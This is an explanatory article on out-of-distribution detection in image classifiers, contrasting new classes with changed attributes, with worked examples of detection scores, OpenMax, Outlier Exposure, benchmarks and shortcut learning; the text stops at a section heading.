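# New Classes and Changed Attributes in Recognition Systems

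## What counts as a new class and what counts as a changed attribute

A recognition system is a computer program that takes an input, most often an image, and reports which category on a fixed list it belongs to. Engineers train the system by running an algorithm over thousands of labelled examples, adjusting the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The categories on the list are the system's classes, and the population the examples came from is its training distribution. In use, the system also receives inputs unlike any of those examples. Some show an object from a category missing from the list, while others show a familiar object with a different colour, background, pose or drawing style. Researchers call both kinds out-of-distribution, or OOD, and the shared name has caused much confusion because the two usually call for different responses. The system should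 decline to name an object from an unlisted category, or learn a new name for it, but it should normally give a familiar object the same name as before, even when its appearance or background has changed.

If a classifier for cows and horses is trained only on colour photographs of animals in green fields, a zebra belongs to a new class, while a cow on a beach belongs to a familiar class but has a changed attribute. Most classifiers assume that the listed classes are the only ones that exist, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the closed-set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes. Under this assumption, the classifier must label the zebra as a cow or a horse unless someone adds a way for it to decline.

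### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

For each image the classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits $l_1, l_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Suppose a photograph of a cow gets a logit of 4 for "cow" and 1 for "horse". Since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^1$ about 2.7, the probabilities are 95% and 5%. If a photograph of a zebra gets −2 for "cow" and 1 for "horse", its higher logit is only 1, compared with 4 for the cow, but the gap between the two logits is still 3, so the output is 95% "horse". The formula cannot assign any probability to "neither", because the probabilities of the two listed classes must add up to 100%.

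A classifier can therefore easily assign high confidence to meaningless inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. Real digits tended to score even higher, and a detector uses that difference in ranking.

A detector gives each input $x$ a score $s(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. In *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), the detector accepts the input as familiar if $s(x) \geq \tau$ and flags it as out-of-distribution otherwise. The simplest score is the top softmax probability. Another is the largest logit, which keeps information that softmax discards. The cow and the zebra above both have a top softmax probability of 95%, but their largest logits are 4 and 1.

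The choice of threshold affects which of two kinds of mistake the system makes. Suppose three photographs of cows and horses, the familiar animals, score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and three of zebras score 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.65 accepts all the familiar animals but also one zebra. Raising it to 0.85 rejects all the zebras but also one familiar animal. No threshold gets all six right, because one zebra scored higher than one of the familiar animals.

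Researchers mostly use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of familiar inputs that the detector accepts against the share of out-of-distribution inputs that it wrongly accepts, as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random familiar input outscores a random out-of-distribution one. The six scores make nine pairs of a photograph and a zebra. The photographs at 0.99 and 0.90 each outscore all three zebras, and the one at 0.70 outscores two, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 90% for the digits and the noise.

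AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when one kind of input is rare, as Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledge. If one animal in ten thousand is a zebra, the threshold of 0.85, which rejects a third of the familiar photographs, will raise thousands of false alarms for each zebra it catches. Papers also differ in the direction of the score. Valdenegro-Toro uses high values to mean "out-of-distribution", which reverses the threshold rule but does not change the AUROC.

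### A model with two kinds of attribute

So far "new class" and "changed attribute" rest on examples. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, give them a more exact footing with a model of how an image comes about, which they adapt from Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*:

$$z \sim p(z), \qquad y^i \sim p(y^i \mid z), \qquad x \sim p(x \mid z)$$

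The sign $\sim$ means "is a random draw from". First comes a hidden state $z$, such as a particular animal standing in a particular place and light. The attributes $y^1, y^2, \dots$ and the image $x$ depend on $z$. An attribute may be as simple as colour or as specific as the shape of a bird's beak.

Wang and colleagues then divide the attributes into two sets. The semantic attributes, $Y_S$, determine the class, while the covariate attributes, $Y_C$, can vary without changing it. For cows and horses, body build and head shape are semantic, while the background, the light and whether the image is a photograph or a drawing are covariate. Semantic shift means that $p_{\text{test}}(Y_S) \neq p_{\text{train}}(Y_S)$, and covariate shift means that $p_{\text{test}}(Y_C) \neq p_{\text{train}}(Y_C)$. In their own example, a self-driving car's vision system has learned to recognise cars by day. A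 semantic shift occurs when a bicycle appears, and a covariate shift occurs when night falls.

An image can undergo either shift or both. Classifiers can be expected to react differently to each, since they are trained to tell semantic attributes apart and ignore the rest. But which attributes count as semantic depends on the list of classes. Stripes are semantic for a classifier that separates horses from zebras and covariate for one whose only relevant class is "member of the horse family". Some cases remain in dispute, such as a cat given to a classifier of dogs and vehicles. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no single framing of distribution shift is best.

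The inequality for semantic shift is also broader than the idea of a new class, because it holds even when only the class proportions change. If cows made up half the training set but make up 80% of the animals on a new farm, the distribution of $Y_S$ has changed without a new class appearing.

### Definitions that disagree

Most papers define the two shifts directly from the input $X$ and the label $Y$, without the hidden variable. They nearly agree on covariate shift, in which $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with images whose label stays "dog", though the dog sits on grass in the training images and wears a raincoat against a dark background in the test images.

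Definitions of semantic shift differ, however. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues require that the training and test sets share no labels. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) requires only that $P(Y)$ differ between training and test. *COOkeD* (2025) also requires a change in $P(Y)$, but one large enough to introduce new classes. Tamang and colleagues instead require a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, and give the example of a fox shown to a classifier of dogs and cats.

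These are not different wordings of one idea, as three simple changes to the cow-and-horse classifier's surroundings make plain:

| What happens | Labels with no overlap | Change in $P(Y)$ | Change in $P(Y \mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only zebras arrive | Semantic shift | Semantic shift | Semantic shift |
| Cows come to outnumber horses | No | Semantic shift | Only for ambiguous images |
| A label keeps its name but changes its meaning | No | Depends on how many animals change label | Semantic shift |

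Wang and colleagues give two definitions of semantic shift in the same paper. The first, which comes before their hidden-variable model, is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ with $P(X)$ unchanged. Read strictly, this excludes the zebra, because the training data had no photographs of zebras and adding them changes $P(X)$. In the widely used survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) make the opposite point, that a shift in $P(Y)$ naturally brings a shift in $P(X)$.

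The lecture notes by Valdenegro-Toro differ most from the other works. They equate feature shift with covariate shift, and they list under it both new semantic classes and the case of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and tested on drawings of dogs. The zebra would therefore count as a covariate shift, a term used in the other works only for cases like the cow on the beach.

The definition based on separate label sets seems the most useful of these for studying new classes. Anyone can check whether it is met by comparing two lists of class names, and a change in the number of cows alone does not meet it.

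### The right response in four cases

With the class on one axis and the attributes on the other, the cow-and-horse classifier can receive four kinds of image:

| | Colour photograph, green field | Changed setting or style |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar class** | Cow in a field: answer "cow" | Cow on a beach: answer "cow" |
| **New class** | Zebra in a field: reject it, or ask for a name | Ink drawing of a zebra: reject it because of the animal, whatever the style |

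In their survey, Yang and colleagues hold that the model should make no prediction for the zebra in the field, since the correct label is not among those it can give. In what they call novelty detection, images rejected this way are used for later learning, and "zebra" may become a third class.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a detector should flag a cow on a beach. *COOkeD* treats such images as in-distribution because the classifier ought to be able to handle them, so it counts flagging the cow as a mistake. Wang and colleagues agree that a classifier should ideally handle them, but point out that accuracy falls when the setting changes, so a warning is useful. A driver, for example, would want to know that the car's vision system has only ever worked by day. In some applications, the changed attribute is exactly what the user is looking for; the survey gives industrial inspection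 and the recognition of forged artworks as examples. For a system meant to classify animals as cows or horses, "cow" is still the right answer.

The ink drawing of the zebra matters mostly for measuring detectors. A detector that reacts only to ink will reject the drawing and appear to have recognised a new class, but it would also reject an ink drawing of a cow and accept the zebra in the field. Test sets that combine a new class with a changed attribute cannot expose this fault. According to *COOkeD*, the commonly used "far" test sets combine both changes, which makes their images easier to detect than those in the "near" sets, where only the class is new. A high AUROC on far images is therefore weak evidence that a detector responds to new classes.

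### Three cases of changed attribute

The right-hand column of the table hides a further distinction, because an attribute can change in more than one sense.

Sometimes an attribute that never had any bearing on the label takes a new value. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) call this diversity shift, and give the example that an aeroplane is an aeroplane whatever its colour. Wiles and colleagues call nearly the same thing unseen data shift, but they require the training set to contain at least two values of the attribute, so that a model has some chance to learn that it is irrelevant. It is therefore reasonable to test a classifier on green shapes after training it on red and blue ones, but a classifier trained only on animals on grass has had less evidence that the background is irrelevant when it is tested on animals on beaches.

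In other cases, the attribute was correlated with the class in training but no longer is. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a simple example in which every training square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue. A model could learn to classify by colour, score perfectly in training and then fail on a blue square. Ye and colleagues call this correlation shift, though it is more commonly called spurious correlation.

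Which of the two applies depends on the training set and cannot be determined from the picture alone. If all the cows and horses in the training set stood on grass, a beach is a new background. If the cows stood on grass and the horses on sand at riding schools, the same beach is evidence for "horse".

Ye and colleagues put numbers on both. Let $a$ be an attribute that does not determine the label, with distribution $p$ in training and $q$ in testing. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the values of $a$ that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal{T}$ the values that occur in both. Then

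$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(a) - q(a)|\, da, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)} \sum_y |p(y \mid a) - q(y \mid a)|\, da$$

Both quantities run from 0 to 1, and when there are only a few backgrounds, the integrals become sums. If every training photograph shows grass and 40% of the test photographs show snow, the diversity shift is half of 0.4, or 0.2. In a second example, the training photographs show equal numbers of cows on grass and horses on sand, and the test photographs spread both animals evenly over both backgrounds. No background is new, so the diversity shift is 0, but the correlation shift is 0.5. If the test photographs instead show every cow on sand and every horse on grass, the correlation shift is 1.

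In both cases the recogniser should ignore the attribute. Once the animal's shape is known, the background adds nothing about its species. The background seemed informative in the skewed training set only because of where people happened to take the photographs, and a classifier that relies on it will fail on a photograph of a cow at the seaside.

The remaining case needs the opposite treatment, because an attribute that made no difference before now does. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, give an example from the Monopoly simulator they built for a research programme on open-world novelty. A player may put houses on a property only after buying every property of its colour. On the standard American board, the two blue properties are Boardwalk and Park Place. If only Boardwalk becomes lime-green, a colour found nowhere else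 on the board, each of the two forms its own group, and its owner can start to build at once. If both become lime-green, hardly anything changes, because they still form a pair.

If a board's colours never vary, a program can memorise which properties belong together and ignore the colours without losing anything. After the first repainting, that program will miss a profitable move. The rules have not changed and no new kind of object has appeared, but the best action now depends on the colour. Valdenegro-Toro gives an everyday parallel in which a mosquito bite is no cause for worry on a summer holiday in Europe but may mean malaria in some parts of Africa.

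The standard definitions handle this case badly. It is not covariate shift, because the right label or action for a given input has changed, and it is not a new class, because the list of categories is the same. Under definitions based on $P(Y \mid X)$, it counts as semantic shift, as the zebra does, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also puts new classes and redefined labels under that heading. But rejecting the input would be the wrong response to a repainted Boardwalk, because the player needs to use the colour.

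This makes the matter hard to settle by training. A model trained to ignore colour, as the aeroplane and red-square examples require, discards information that the Monopoly player needs. A single picture of the new board also does not show that colour now matters. Learning that requires knowledge of the rules, new labels or some experience of the results.

Researchers hold five main views on what a recogniser should do about such changes. Much of the work on OOD detection and open-set recognition, the task of classifying known classes while rejecting all others, assumes that a system should detect new classes and refuse to name them. Robustness researchers want the answer to stay the same when the background, colour or style changes. Advocates of failure detection want a system to flag whatever it gets wrong, whether the cause is a new class or a changed attribute. Theorists of open-world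 novelty hold that what counts as new depends on the task and the available actions. Others expect very broad training on images and text to reduce both problems, because it leaves fewer classes and styles absent from the training data.

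## The view that new classes should be detected and rejected

The closed-set assumption limits a classifier's accuracy. If a system can answer only "horse", "cow" or "sheep", and one photograph in five shows some other animal, its accuracy cannot exceed 80%, however much it trains on those three classes. Researchers in open-set recognition conclude that the classifier needs one more possible answer, "none of these".

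*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) argued for that extra answer by distinguishing recognition from classification. A classification system chooses among a given set of classes, while a recognition system has to pick out the few classes it knows from a much larger number of things it does not know. For example, a biologist may care about a single species of fish, and a face-verification system must treat everyone except the claimed person as a possible impostor. Engineers can collect good examples of that fish or face, but not of everything else.

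Adding an "other" class of assorted pictures solves only part of this problem. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, accept such a class for uninteresting objects that engineers know about in advance, but point out that nobody can train on every unknown object. The resulting mistakes can be dangerous. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, mention a self-driving car that has to interpret every object as one from its training list. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, worry that a system for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones could mistake a dangerous species it has never seen for a safe one it knows.

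### Open-space risk

Scheirer and colleagues treat each image as a point in a space of measurements. Open space is the region far from all the training examples, where the system has no good basis for any label, but many classifiers still assign labels there. A linear support vector machine, a common classifier at the time, draws a flat boundary between the dogs and the other animals in its training set and labels everything on one side "dog". In their illustration, the other animals are birds and frogs, and a raccoon falls on the dog side of the boundary, far from any dog.

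Their measure of this danger is

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

where $f(x)$ is 1 wherever the system reports the class and 0 elsewhere, $O$ is the open space, and $S_O$ is a large ball that contains both the open space and the training examples of the class. The result is the share of the territory labelled "dog" that lies far from any known dog. Suppose there is only one measurement, which runs from 0 to 100, and all the training dogs fall between 0 and 2. A system that says "dog" for every value has an open-space risk of 98/100, or 0.98. If it stops saying "dog" above 3, the risk falls to 1/3. The authors' own method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary of this kind.

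A system could also lower the risk by almost never applying the label "dog", so Scheirer and colleagues minimise $R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets its weight relative to the risk.

Bendale and Boult note that the definition does not specify how to measure distance or in which space. It also covers only unknown objects that lie far from the training data, as a raccoon may lie far from every dog. A zebra is close to a horse, so a second boundary tight enough to exclude zebras might exclude many horses too.

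### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult brought the idea to deep networks with OpenMax, a method applied after ordinary training. It uses the whole pattern of logits. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark tends to get a high logit for "hammerhead", fairly high ones for other sharks and for whales, and low ones for birds and baseballs. For each class, OpenMax averages the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly and measures how far each image's logits are from that average. It fits a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest distances (20 per class in the main experiments). The curve turns a new image's distance from the average into a probability that the image is an outlier for that class.

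OpenMax then takes the classes with the highest logits, usually the top ten, and removes a share $r_i$ from each. The share grows with the outlier probability and is smaller for lower-ranked classes. Whatever it removes becomes the logit of an added class, "unknown", with the index 0:

$$\hat{l}_i = l_i\,(1 - r_i), \qquad \hat{l}_0 = \sum_i l_i\, r_i$$

The system applies softmax to the scores for the known classes and "unknown" together. It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

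Suppose a zebra gets logits of 4 for "horse" and 0 for both "cow" and "sheep". Ordinary softmax gives "horse" a probability of 96.5%. If this pattern is so unlike a typical horse's that OpenMax removes 80% of the horse logit, "horse" keeps 0.8 and "unknown" receives 3.2. The probabilities become about 8% for "horse" and 85% for "unknown".

OpenMax was tested on AlexNet, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. Of the 80,000 test images, 50,000 showed known classes and 15,000 came from 360 ImageNet categories that the network had not learned. The other 15,000 were "fooling" images, generated by an algorithm so that a network would classify them with high confidence as objects that people do not see in them. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly (4.3% of the test set) than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more (12.3%) than the network without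 a rejection option.

Some of the gain comes from the fooling images, which OpenMax rejected very well but which a wildlife camera will rarely capture. Bendale and Boult concede that OpenMax is unlikely to reject new classes that are slight variations on known ones. An unfamiliar kind of shark may produce nearly the same pattern of logits as a familiar kind, only weaker, so they also kept the threshold on the winning probability. They leave the system's designer to decide how to handle rejected images.

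### Three scores from the same logits

Simpler detectors do without the extra class and apply a threshold to a single number computed from the logits. The three most common scores are the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit and the negative energy:

$$s_{\text{softmax}} = \max_i \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}, \qquad s_{\text{logit}} = \max_i l_i, \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_j e^{l_j}$$

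Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced the third. They define energy with the opposite sign and flip it so that familiar images score higher; the formula here sets their temperature parameter to 1. Suppose the logits for "horse", "cow" and "sheep" are 9, 2 and 1 for a photograph of a horse, and 4, 0 and 0 for the zebra:

| Score | Horse (9, 2, 1) | Zebra (4, 0, 0) |
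|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Maximum logit | 9 | 4 |
| Negative energy | 9.001 | 4.036 |

The softmax score barely changes, because a lead of 4 is already enough to bring it close to 1, while the maximum logit and the negative energy both drop by more than half. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the softmax score equals the maximum logit minus the negative energy, which is 9 − 9.001 for the horse and 4 − 4.036 for the zebra. Both quantities tend to be high for familiar images, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of the difference a detector needs to tell familiar images from new ones. They found the same pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and dogs. One familiar photograph and one picture of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of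 11.19 and 7.11.

The size of the improvement depends on the measure. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images, the softmax score wrongly accepted an average of 51% of the outliers across six test sets, while the energy score accepted 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and softmax did better on two of the six sets. The maximum logit has been tested on a wider range of tasks. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, found that it beat earlier detectors in all their large-scale tests, which included handling images with several labels and marking strange objects in street scenes.

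Neither score has a firm basis in training, however, because the usual loss does not fix the overall level of the logits. Adding 5 to each of the zebra's logits would leave every probability and the loss unchanged, but would raise its maximum logit to 9, the same as the horse's. In practice, familiar images do tend to get higher logits, but a change in the training method can weaken this tendency. When Wang and colleagues used Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.5% to 95.8%, but the maximum logit's average AUROC against images from other datasets fell from 94.4% to 86.6%. The AUROC did not fall in their tests with held-out classes.

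*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that unfamiliar images tend to have flatter logits and proposes another score, the average gap between the highest logit and the rest. The gap is 7.5 for the horse and 4 for the zebra. Adding a constant to every logit does not change the gap, so this score, like softmax, discards the logits' overall level.

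### Missing features and new ones

The familiarity hypothesis, which Lang and colleagues attribute to Dietterich and Guyer (2022), is that a new object usually has low logits because the network detects few of the features it has learned. On this account, a detector responds to the absence of familiar features rather than to the new ones.

A logit is a weighted sum of features, $l_k = \sum_j w_{kj} z_j$, where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the image and $w_{kj}$ is its weight for class $k$. Suppose the horse's logit of 9 consists of 2 for the long muzzle, 2 for the hooves, 3 for the flowing mane and 2 for the plain coat. A zebra has the muzzle and the hooves but an upright mane and a striped coat, so it gets 4. The stripes add nothing because telling horses, cows and sheep apart did not require a feature for stripes. A donkey also has the muzzle, the hooves and an upright mane,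 but its coat is plain, so it gets 6. A teapot has none of these features and gets about 0.

With a threshold of 5.5, the detector rejects the teapot and the zebra but accepts the donkey as a horse. It also rejects a horse behind a hedge that hides its muzzle and hooves, because the mane and coat contribute only 5. It accepts a photograph of a horse beside a zebra, because the horse supplies all the features the detector needs. Raising the threshold to 7 would reject the donkey, but also any horse whose mane is out of view.

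Measurements inside networks fit this account. Wang and colleagues found that images of known classes produce larger feature values overall than images of new classes or images from other datasets. They also followed the strongest responses through the layers of a network trained on four of the CIFAR-10 classes. In the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, images of the other six classes produced much the same responses as images of the four known classes, and differences appeared only in later layers. This would be expected if a new animal has ordinary fur and legs but not the combination that identifies a known class.

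Overlap of this kind causes errors even with handwritten digits. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025), a network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 classified an 8 as a 3, which shares most of its curves. The paper's detector had an AUROC of 89.2% on the unseen digits. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the known digits, it accepted 44% of the unseen ones.

### Ordinary accuracy as a guide

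If detectors depend on familiar features, a network that has learned more precise features should also be better at detecting when they are missing. Vaze and colleagues tested whether classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes, or closed-set accuracy, are also better at detecting new ones. They trained three open-set methods on the standard small benchmarks, most of which split one dataset into known and new classes. CIFAR-10, for example, supplies six known classes and four new ones. Across methods and datasets, the correlation between closed-set accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. Many people had expected the reverse, because a very accurate classifier might fit the known classes too closely.

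They then improved the simplest method, a plain classifier with a softmax score, by training it for longer, varying the training images more and softening the labels slightly. On TinyImageNet, where the network learns 20 classes and must detect 180 others, this raised its AUROC from 57.7% to 82.7%. Using the maximum logit as the score instead raised it to 83.0%, while the best specialised method had reached 79.3%. Across all six benchmarks, the improved baseline beat the previous best results by 0.7 points on average. Much of the gain that earlier papers credited to special open-set methods may therefore have come from better training.

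The link was weaker for networks trained on ImageNet. Across many network designs, the correlation was 0.88 when the new classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. The lower correlation accounts for only about 40% of the variation. Within the ResNet family alone, the correlation was nearly perfect.

Vaze and colleagues explain the link by calibration. A calibrated classifier is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. They expect stronger classifiers to be better calibrated, which would make low confidence a better sign of a new class. This explanation seems incomplete, because calibration concerns images of known classes. A perfectly calibrated classifier of horses, cows and sheep could still be certain that every zebra is a horse. More precise features seem a likelier explanation. This fits Lang and colleagues' finding that training on species names gave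 better detection than training on coarser groups such as families, even when the new animals were only distantly related to the known ones.

### Easy and hard new classes

Scheirer and colleagues had measured the difficulty of an open-set problem by its openness, which depends only on numbers of classes:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}}}}$$

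Here $N_{\text{target}}$ is the number of classes the system should identify. A system with 1,000 training classes, all of them targets, has an openness of 18% if the test adds 1,000 new classes and 59% if it adds 10,000. When Vaze and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind, the tenfold increase in new classes lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. The similarity of the new classes to the known ones affected AUROC about ten times as much.

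The Semantic Shift Benchmark measures this similarity between new and known classes on ImageNet and three other image collections, of birds, cars and aircraft. For ImageNet, it uses the dataset's tree of concepts, in which "elephant" sits below "placental", "mammal", "vertebrate" and "animal". It adds up each candidate class's distances to all 1,000 known classes, then puts 1,000 distant classes in the easy split and 1,000 close ones in the hard split. The bird images have labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and a new species counts as hard if its attributes closely match those of a known species.

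A plain classifier using the maximum logit had an AUROC of 78.7% on the easy ImageNet split and 72.8% on the hard one. On the easy and hard splits, its AUROC was 88.3% and 79.3% for birds, and 90.7% and 82.3% for aircraft.

Lang and colleagues tested networks with 745 known bird species and new species grouped by their distance in the biological family tree. They trained every network from scratch so that the "new" birds could not have appeared in earlier training data. For new species in the same genus as a known one, the AUROC was 68.0%, compared with 75.3% in a parallel test with insects. The networks mistake a new species for its known relative with high confidence, a problem Lang and colleagues call the "familiarity trap".

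Detection mostly became easier as the new classes became more distant, but it was harder again at the largest distance, where the new classes were plants and fungi. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants often appeared in the background of the training photographs, so they were already familiar to the network. If so, this is good evidence for the familiarity hypothesis, because ferns don't look like birds.

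Their study also found an exception to the link between detection and accuracy on known species. They penalised the network for learning features that identify a bird's genus, family or order, hoping to make it rely on features specific to each species. Increasing the penalty improved detection of the closest new species but lowered accuracy on the known ones, until the penalty became so strong that detection suffered too. At a moderate setting, the AUROC rose from 68.0% to 69.9% for birds and from 75.3% to 76.6% for insects. Rewarding the shared features instead also raised it, to 69.3% and 76.6%. Detection can therefore improve without better accuracy, but because both treatments helped, the experiment does not establish that shared features were the obstacle.

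### Training on examples of the unknown

Another approach is to train the network on unfamiliar images as well as its normal classes. In Outlier Exposure, a method published in 2019 by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, these images come from a large auxiliary collection, and for each image the network learns to spread its probability evenly across the normal classes. With three normal classes, a photograph of a teapot from the collection should get a probability of one third for each class.

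Wang and colleagues found that this nearly solved the usual small tests. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the maximum logit's average AUROC against six other image collections rose from 94.4% to 98.6%. On small benchmarks with held-out classes, its average rose from 90.3% to 93.6%, although its AUROC on TinyImageNet, the hardest of them, fell by about a point.

They then ran the same comparison on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, with two auxiliary collections, Places (photographs of scenes) and YFCC15M (15 million photographs from Flickr). The table gives the AUROC for two of the benchmark's four parts.

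| Training | ImageNet, easy / hard | Birds, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.3 / 75.1 | 88.3 / 79.3 |
| Outlier Exposure with Places | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.2 / 73.8 |
| Outlier Exposure with YFCC15M | 79.4 / 72.6 | 75.2 / 70.3 |

With Places, the method did slightly better than plain training on both ImageNet splits but worse on birds, cars and aircraft. With YFCC15M, it did worse on all eight splits.

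Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the choice of auxiliary images. In the small tests, these were 300,000 random pictures that happened to resemble the test outliers. The training pictures most similar to a given outlier came from the auxiliary collection in the small tests, but often did not in the large ones. By two different measures of distance, detection was worse the further the auxiliary images lay from the test outliers. Replacing the random pictures with YFCC photographs in the small tests did not improve the results.

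The near-perfect scores on small benchmarks therefore partly reflect earlier exposure to the test's content. At ImageNet scale, the original objection to an "other" class applies again, because even 15 million photographs may not contain anything close to the next unknown bird. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved more generally that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which outliers matter. Whatever rule a detector uses, the new images could be of the sort it accepts. Outlier Exposure makes its assumption through the choice of auxiliary pictures, and open-space risk assumes that unknown objects lie far from known ones.

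### Closely related classes in 2025

Similar classes remain much harder to detect than distant ones, but results from 2025 show progress. *ClusterMine* (2025) compares detectors that match images with words. On the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the oldest of these methods has an AUROC of 79.7% and the paper's own method has 86.0%, which still leaves about one pair in seven in the wrong order. On NINCOv2, a hand-picked collection with almost no overlap with the known classes, the scores are 92.5% and 95.9%. These detectors use networks trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures, and some of the "new" classes may have been in that training data, so the figures are not directly comparable with those of Lang and colleagues.

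*ClusterMine* also shows that a poor test set can give misleading results. About 60% of the content of the Places test images overlaps with the known classes, so a detector can score well by rejecting things it should accept. The method with the best result on Places had the worst result on NINCOv2.

*BootOOD* (2025) states that detecting semantically similar classes without losing ordinary accuracy "remains an open problem". It adds that training against a wide variety of outliers can reduce accuracy on the known classes and still miss new classes that closely resemble them.

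In all these tests, the system classifies or rejects one image at a time. A system on a car or a robot must first find the objects in a scene, and it may overlook a new one. An overlooked object never receives a score, so no threshold can reject it. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark with near, far and "farther" unknown objects, counts overlooked objects separately from those that the system mistakes for known ones.

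## The view that changed attributes should make no difference

Robustness researchers want a classifier to call a cow on a beach a cow, so they measure accuracy on the changed pictures and give no credit for flagging them. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) write the quantity they want to raise as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big]$$

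Here $(x,y)$ is a picture and its label from the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $c$ is a change such as added fog, and $f(c(x))$ is the classifier's answer for the changed picture. The formula averages over everyday changes, whereas work on adversarial attacks considers the worst small change that somebody could design against a particular classifier.

Image attributes change often enough in ordinary use to matter. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* lists blurred images from faulty cameras and fog heavier than the designers planned for. A car whose recognition system rejected every foggy image would be of little use in fog.

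Wang and colleagues note a tension between being robust to a changed attribute and detecting it. If a network ignored fog perfectly, it would give a cow in fog and a cow in sunshine the same logits, so no score computed from the logits could reveal the fog.

### How training produces shortcuts

Ordinary training searches for the network settings with the lowest average loss on the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation. The loss on one example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the right label. The network can lower the average loss by using any attribute that helps predict the label, even one unrelated to the animal.

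Suppose again that most cows stand on grass and most horses on sand, with equal numbers of each animal. Early in training, the network can make out the animal's shape well enough to classify 90% of the photographs correctly. The background alone would get 95% right, and the two clues err independently. The network's average loss is at best 0.33 if it uses only the shape but can fall to 0.12 if it uses both clues, so training leads it to use both. When the clues conflict, the network follows the background because it is more reliable, and accuracy rises to 95%.

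The next photographs come from farms where either animal is equally likely to stand on either surface. The network still follows the background whenever it conflicts with the shape, so its accuracy drops to 50% and its loss rises to 0.79. The shape alone would still have given the right answer 90% of the time. Following the background was the best policy for the training photographs, given the clues available, so the problem does not show up on test photographs from the training farms.

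Researchers call this shortcut learning. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give several examples from earlier work. Most ImageNet photographs of butterflies also show flowers, and most photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding the fish. Networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals.

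A network can also rely on a shortcut because it is easier to learn, even if it is no more reliable than the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated an experiment with pictures that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle determined the label. When the digit also matched the label in every training picture, the network relied on the digit, and its accuracy on the worst mismatched combination of digit and vehicle was 0%.

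### Average and worst-group accuracy

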